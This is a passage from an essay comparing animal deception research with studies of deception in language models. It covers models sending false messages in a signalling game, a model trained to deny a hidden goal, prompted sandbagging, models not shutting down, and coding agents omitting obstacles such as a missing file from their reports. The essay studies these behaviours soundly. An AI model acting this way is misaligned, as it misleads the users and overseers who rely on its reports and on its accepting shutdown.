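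The website gives no source for the story and does not record what the attendants signed to Koko first. Even if the story is accurate, it is hard to interpret. A kitten cannot tear out a steel sink, so if Koko knew that nobody would believe her, she was joking or telling a bald-faced lie. If she did not know, she may have been trying to blame the kitten, or she may have learned that drawing attention to something else helps when people are angry.

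In *Conversations With a Gorilla*, Patterson (1978) wrote that she had come to cherish Koko's lies, but admitted that lying was "difficult to prove empirically". Koko often gave wrong answers for reasons other than lying. She once insisted that a white towel was red, then grinned and held up a tiny speck of red lint that had been sticking to it.

Patterson also questioned Koko about a bite three days after it happened. Koko signed "bite", although she had called it a scratch at the time. The mark did resemble a scratch, and Koko used both signs in the later conversation, so this may not have been a lie followed by a confession.

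### What Terrace found on the videotapes

Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who signed to him, and he learned 125 signs. His teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, which at first seemed to follow rules. For example, "more" usually came first.

In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) analysed three and a half hours of videotape and found that 87 per cent of Nim's utterances came directly after a teacher's, compared with about 69 per cent for children at a similar stage. In 39 per cent of these utterances, Nim only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. Children at that stage did this in 18 per cent of their utterances, falling to 2 per cent as their language developed. None of Nim's teachers had noticed how much he depended on them.

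Terrace and colleagues found the same pattern in films of other apes. In a television film that included Koko, a teacher made each of Koko's signs immediately before she did. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare this unconscious prompting to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's cues.

This does not prove that anyone prompted "Cat did it". The film showed only a little of Koko's signing, and a teacher who prompts the expected answer will not usually get a false one. But a question such as "Did the cat do it?" would have given Koko most of the signs she needed, and without a full recording, nobody can rule out such a question.

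Terrace and colleagues were studying grammar, which a liar may not need. An ape that answered "Who broke this?" with the single sign "cat" could be lying if it understood the question and the sign. Terrace later argued in *Why Chimpanzees Can’t Learn Language* that chimpanzees cannot even learn words, because they sign to demand rewards and not to name things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on animal communication calls the arguments for this unpersuasive. Nim's teachers sometimes saw him sign "apple" at a knife used for cutting apples. He may have been confused about the sign, or he may just have wanted an apple. Even if the article is right that apes can know what signs mean, asking for an apple with a sign is not making a statement.

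### How close have animals come to lying?

Two chimpanzees in Woodruff and Premack's study probably came closest to lying. They learned to point a competitive trainer to an empty container, although they knew where the food was. They were addressing the trainer, and if their pointing meant "the food is here", they knew it was false.

The chimpanzees may have pointed to get a result rather than to tell the trainer where the food was. With the cooperative trainer, pointing to a container brought them the food inside, so the gesture could have been a request. With the competitive trainer, it could have been a way of sending him to the wrong container. The chimpanzees also took so long to start pointing to the wrong container that they may only have learned that doing so got them the food.

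The bonobos that pointed out a hidden treat to a partner who had not seen where it went would be good subjects for a better test. Researchers could introduce a new partner who keeps any treat he finds, and let him see where the treat was hidden in only half of the trials. A bonobo that wanted to mislead him should point to the wrong cup only when he did not know where the treat was, and should do so within the first few trials. One that had merely learned to point away from the food when he was the partner would do so whether or not he had seen it hidden.

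Success would be strong evidence that the bonobo intended its partner to believe something false. No animal is yet known to have done this. Researchers would still have to show that the pointing was a statement and not a way of influencing what the partner did. No one has tested whether any animal treats itself as answerable for what it signals.

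## Does deception by AI systems require anything like intent?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write in ordinary language, so it is usually clear what they have stated but much less clear what they intend, if they intend anything. Some AI researchers have therefore defined deception by its effects, as biologists did with fireflies.

### Definitions borrowed from animal signals

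In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind adopted Searcy and Nowicki's definition almost unchanged, with an AI system as the signaller and a person as the receiver. They chose it because it does not rely on attributing intent to AI systems, which they thought was difficult for existing systems and might remain so.

The definition of deception for AI systems differs from the one for animals only in that it counts withholding a signal. Rival animals have no reason to expect cooperation from each other, but people expect an AI assistant to cooperate, so its silence can mislead them. White lies also count, because the definition does not require the deceived person to lose anything.

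Biologists have to estimate how an animal benefits from its survival and reproduction, which are hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers choose what benefits an AI system when they set its training objective. They think this makes it useful to distinguish deception from error by whether the system benefits, since designers cannot remove every error but can change what the system gains by misleading people.

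Benefit is harder to define after training. A chatbot talking to a customer usually receives no reward, so "benefit" has to mean something like "training would have scored this reply highly". A system can also benefit by luck, like the bird that panicked at a harmless shape. For example, a chatbot that lacks a real reference may invent one and happen to please the user.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, try to exclude such cases without mentioning intent. They call an invented reference a hallucination if it results only from a lack of knowledge. They call it deception if the system produces such falsehoods more often when they are useful to it, keeps doing so in similar situations, and controlled experiments show that the falsehoods change what people believe and do. Researchers can measure these things, whereas they can seldom observe the evolutionary history that Artiga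 and Paternotte's functional account relies on.

However, their formal definition does refer to the signaller's mind. It requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, but the receiver's belief can be true. Suppose a chatbot wrongly believes a shop is closed and tells a customer that it is open. If the customer's visit benefits the chatbot, this counts as deception even though the shop is open. Sartre's prisoner made the same mistake when he sent his interrogators to the right cemetery. To apply the definition, somebody also has to find out what the chatbot believes.

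### Eighteen models in a signalling game

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) adapted Mitchell's conditions for deception in animals for much the same reason. They wanted to know whether language models mislead others without being told to, and whether they do so more when it benefits them.

In the main game, each player chooses A or B. The model scores if the choices match, and the other player scores if they differ. The model chooses first, then sends a message in its own words, and then the other player chooses. If the model has chosen A but writes "I've decided to choose B," an opponent who believes the message will choose A, and the model scores. Taylor and Bergen ran each version of the game 144 times with each of 18 models and counted how often the message contradicted the choice. All the models sent contradictory messages in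 at least some versions.

They then changed the game in four ways.

| Change to the game | Why the model might mislead less | Models that did so significantly less |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are zero | There is nothing to win | 11 of 18 |
| The other player chooses before the model sends its message | The message comes too late to matter | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | Honesty helps both | 4 of 18 |
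| The prompt says "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | The model may follow the hint | 8 of 18 |

Taylor and Bergen found that sensitivity to the scores remained statistically significant in four models after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This third result is uncertain, because the paper's discussion says it held in one model. Models that did better on two reasoning tests also tended to adjust more to whether misleading was advantageous, with correlations of about 0.55.

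The highest rate of false messages in the main game was about 50 per cent. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideally rational player would mislead this often against an equally rational opponent. But a player that picked its choice and its message by separate coin tosses would also send false messages half the time. If half the messages are false, they carry no information about the choice, so by Skyrms's measure they are not even misinformation. They would mislead only an opponent who trusted them, as Taylor and Bergen assume the opponent does. The study did not measure whether the messages fooled anyone.

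Chance would not explain why many models misled less often when misleading gained them nothing. In the cooperative game, models also announced the cooperative choice and then took the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in only 66. But some of the false messages may have come from an unclear prompt. When Taylor and Bergen told one model, Llama 3 70B, more explicitly what the other player knew, it misled significantly less often in the main game. The models tested included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which newer ones have overtaken, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

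Taylor and Bergen do not think their results are evidence either way on whether models scheme intentionally. The results do not quite establish functional deception either, since that depends on why the behaviour exists. They do show that in many models false messages vary with what there is to gain, much as a capuchin's false alarms vary with the bananas available.

### Intent as a difference in behaviour

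In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition that requires intent but makes it something researchers can test from behaviour. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate its three conditions for one agent to deceive another about a claim:

1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision.
2. The other believes the claim, which is false.
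3. The deceiver does not believe the claim.

In this sense, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true and would act differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, explain their idea of intent with two examples. Alice waters her plants and intends them to grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

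*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a game to show how this applies to deception. An army is strong nine times out of ten, and it knows its own strength. Its enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak, but sees only whether the army defends its position or retreats. The army scores 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. Since most armies that defend are strong, the enemy does best to attack only those that retreat.

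| What a weak army does | Its score in the game | Its score if the enemy were certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defends (a bluff) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreats (honest) | 1 | 3 |

A weak army does better by bluffing, but if it were safe from attack anyway, it would do better by retreating. Its reason for bluffing is therefore to prevent the attack, so that is what it intends. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. Since the army does not share that belief, it has deceived the enemy.

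The third condition requires only that a deceiver lack the false belief, not that it hold the true one. An army that always defends, whether it is strong or weak, meets this condition because its behaviour does not reveal any belief about its strength.

The first condition is also modest, because the deceiver has to intend to cause the other's decision but not the other's false belief. A capuchin that had learned to clear a platform by hiccuping, and that kept quiet if its neighbours were already leaving, would seem to meet all three conditions, although it may be at level 1 and have no idea that its neighbours believe anything. A capuchin that hiccups only because it is anxious would probably keep hiccuping as they left, and so fail the first condition. Ward's definition therefore separates a learned tactic from a by-product of emotion, but it does not require what philosophers usually mean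 by an intention to deceive.

Ward and colleagues applied the test of intent to GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By their definition, GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user an ambulance.

The test can also give the wrong result, because researchers guarantee an outcome to a language model by telling it that the outcome will happen, and this can change the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make the explosive. It more probably refused because the extra sentence made the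 request look dangerous.

### Is research on scheming repeating the mistakes of ape-language research?

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see these problems as part of a pattern. Their 2025 paper is about AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. They find the same faults in early research on ape language.

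The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. But nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance, and ape-language research lost its credibility only when Terrace systematically counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. GPT-4 is famously said to have pretended to be blind to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the prompts are not public.

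Summerfield and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The model gave more wrong answers, and the researchers warned that AI systems might hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may just have followed instructions. In other studies, a model receives conflicting instructions, for instance to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down. A model that sometimes fails to shut down is doing much the same thing as one that wavers between recommending two desserts, although it sounds more alarming.

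Summerfield and colleagues set a higher standard for deception than Ward's third condition. They say a deceiver must mislead another with false information "whilst privately maintaining an accurate representation of the true state of affairs". If researchers cannot show that a system meets this standard, they advise caution with words that imply a mind.

Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who had worked on four of the studies they discuss, published a reply. He agreed that research on scheming needed more rigour, but thought the need for controls depended on the question. They are essential for finding out how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is easy to make a model do almost anything by asking. They matter less when researchers are looking for failures in a model's training, since a single failure disproves the claim that the model always follows its rules. Similarly, the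 story of Figan's stifled food calls may show that a chimpanzee can hold back a call, but not how often chimpanzees do.

Hubinger strongly disagreed with Summerfield and colleagues about mental language. They had compared a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster on stage without telling us much about his own desires. Hubinger replied that this was a reason to use mental terms. If a model plays characters that have beliefs and desires, researchers can describe the characters in those terms. The default assistant, which most people deal with, is one of these characters.

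He is right that someone misled by a character is still misled. But calling a character deceitful helps predict what it will do only if it stays much the same across situations, and Summerfield and colleagues doubt that it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) agrees with Hubinger that strategic deception is hard to discuss without mental terms, but it also gives grounds for this doubt. It argues that beliefs can be harder to attribute to language models than to humans or animals, because the beliefs change easily with context and because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

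Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes is limited. AI models become more capable every few months, so finding only weak evidence of scheming in one model offers little reassurance about the next.

### Do models say things that they represent as false?

Whether models meet Summerfield and colleagues' standard depends partly on evidence, and researchers have produced a good deal of it since 2025. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination, mainly in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. A model hallucinates when it gets a simple factual question wrong with no reason to lie. It lies if it knows the answer but gives a false one because of an instruction or some other incentive. The researchers expect more false answers in the second case because models follow instructions, so these lies are weak evidence that a model would lie unprompted.

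*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses harmless questions that do not instruct the model to deceive. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and measures intention and behaviour separately. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes the task, in which a model has to answer whether one entity can contact another through a series of links. If the model makes more errors when a link is missing than when the links are complete, or the reverse, the 2025 study treats this as a sign of a hidden preference. The study also compares the model's answer with its later answer to a simpler question. But a model that merely tended to answer "yes" would also make more errors when a link was missing, without gaining anything by misleading people.

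Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the machine stays silent because of a coin toss, not because silence benefits it.

To test whether a real model states falsehoods because it gains from them, Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of falsehood. A model that has made an illegal trade can keep its gains by denying it, whereas one that has not traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours falsehood only when it gains from it, the gain is probably part of the reason. The comparison should use the probabilities the model gives to each answer, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and may produce a false answer that had a low probability.

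In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that deceptive-looking behaviour could arise without a deceptive mechanism. But the experiments also gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer, an effect similar to the one the snake experiments looked for in chimpanzees. The model may still be following a pattern from its training text, in which people often lie to those who don't know the truth. Shkolnikov therefore concludes that even a deceptive mechanism would not make the model the true author of the deception.

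The strongest evidence that a model can represent one thing and say another comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. To avoid the dispute about intent, they look for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if any of three things is true:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
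- The model says it once the researchers remove a pressure to say the opposite.
- The model could not have done well in its training without taking it in.

Their main tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but researchers had trained one of them to have it, so only its denial was false. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and nobody could have told from them which model was lying. Given one false denial and one true one, the probe would rate the false one as more likely to be a lie 99.5 per cent of the time. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the true ones.

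The probe had learned mostly from a different kind of falsehood, where the conversation itself showed what was true, so it was unlikely to be detecting an irrelevant difference between the two models. This is good evidence that the lying model carried information that its denial was false, as Summerfield and colleagues require. It does not show that the model denied the goal in order to mislead anyone, and Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect that. Researchers had also put the goal there themselves, but the probes picked up falsehoods from well-known open models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure as well.

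Models that play a role are harder to classify as honest or deceptive. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models that had taken on characters with worldviews from other historical periods. Taking on these characters only partly shifted the models' internal representations of what is true, and left the models neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive. If so, there may be no single answer to what a model believes while it speaks as someone else, and a definition of deception that depends on the speaker's belief will not always give a clear result.

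### The missing file

These experiments mostly concern false statements, but AI systems can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as an earlier one on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work.

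Suppose a coding agent cannot find a file it needs, works around the gap and hands over the result without mentioning the workaround. Whether this omission counts as deception depends on which definition is used.

| Whose definition | Is the omission deception? |
|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if the user accepts the work as complete and training rewards work that users accept |
| Taylor and Bergen | Not by their measure, which counts only explicit statements that contradict what the model did |
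| Chen and colleagues | Yes, if such omissions are more common when they help the model, keep recurring and change what users do |
| Ward and three colleagues (2023) | Yes, if the model left out the file to get the work accepted, the user believes that nothing was missing, and the model does not |
| Summerfield and colleagues | Only if the model misleads the user with false information while privately representing the truth |
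| Hollinsworth and colleagues | They look for knowing falsehoods, so only if the model also says something it believes to be false, such as "I checked every file" |

Silence misleads others only when they have learned to expect a signal, as with the monkeys that found food. An AI agent that leaves out obstacles therefore misleads users most when it usually mentions them.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can usually report obstacles when told to, but it does not explain why they had left them out. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model playing a company's assistant did not tell auditors about a questionable request. They point out that the model may never have classed the request as unethical. A coding agent might likewise treat a missing file as a detail it had dealt with.

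Researchers could apply Ward's test of intent by telling the agent, in half of the trials, that the user will accept the work whatever the report says. If the agent then mentioned missing files more often, that would suggest it had stayed silent in the other trials to get the work accepted. The researchers would need a comparison message of similar length on another subject, in case extra attention to the report made the agent more thorough. They could also use a probe to check whether the agent still represented the file as missing when it wrote its report.

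### Where the comparison with animals holds

Training can shape a language model to mislead, much as natural selection shaped the firefly. If people rate confident reports more highly than reports full of problems, training will favour whatever produces confident reports, including a habit of leaving problems out. The model need not understand that it is misleading anyone, just as the careless shopkeeper did not. Functional definitions suit such cases well, and Kenton and colleagues plausibly argue that it is easier to find out what training rewarded than what benefited an animal's ancestors.

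Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, a source of deception with no close parallel in fireflies or capuchins. A model can reproduce a trick from a novel without ever having been rewarded for it. Shkolnikov compares this to someone reading out a misleading script that another person wrote, which may deceive the listener even though the strategy came from the script.

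In other respects, researchers can learn far more about a model than about an animal. They can run a model many times from the same state and change one sentence of its input, but they can't put a gelada pair back on the same hillside with only the leader's position changed. They can also look for a record of the truth inside the model while it produces a false statement. Because models use words, the meaning of their falsehoods is fairly clear, unlike that of a capuchin's hiccup. A model that knowingly denies a hidden goal is closer to lying than any animal described so far, although it is still uncertain whether the model is trying to make anyone believe the denial.

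### Predicting harm and assigning blame

Starace and colleagues propose grading research on deceptive AI the way laboratories grade research on dangerous microbes. The grade would depend on what a system could do, and a researcher's good intentions would not lower it. A first estimate of harm can reasonably set aside the system's own intentions too. A company that relies on incomplete software has the same problem whether its coding agent hid a missing file or overlooked it. Shkolnikov also accepts that behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, but finds them too coarse for explaining why a model misled someone.

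Ward's kind of intent does matter for predicting future harm, for the same reason that it mattered whether the shopkeeper was careless or a cheat. If the company starts checking every report for missing files, an agent that left them out to get its work accepted may start to leave out something else. This holds even if the agent has no mind, because the prediction depends on how the agent adapts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar point when it calls the risk case for scheming and deception "intrinsically intentional".

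Ward's kind of intent is neither necessary nor sufficient for blame. Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, but he knew that he would, and she can blame him for it. A capuchin that has learned to clear a platform might pass the test, but nobody would think it had done anything wrong. An AI system could also pass without being something it makes sense to blame.

Starace and colleagues hold that developers are expected to understand their systems, so ignorance of a system's deceptive function does not excuse them. This seems too strict if nobody could have foreseen the deception. But a developer that rewarded an agent for finished work and never checked whether its reports left anything out would be negligent, even if the agent intended nothing.
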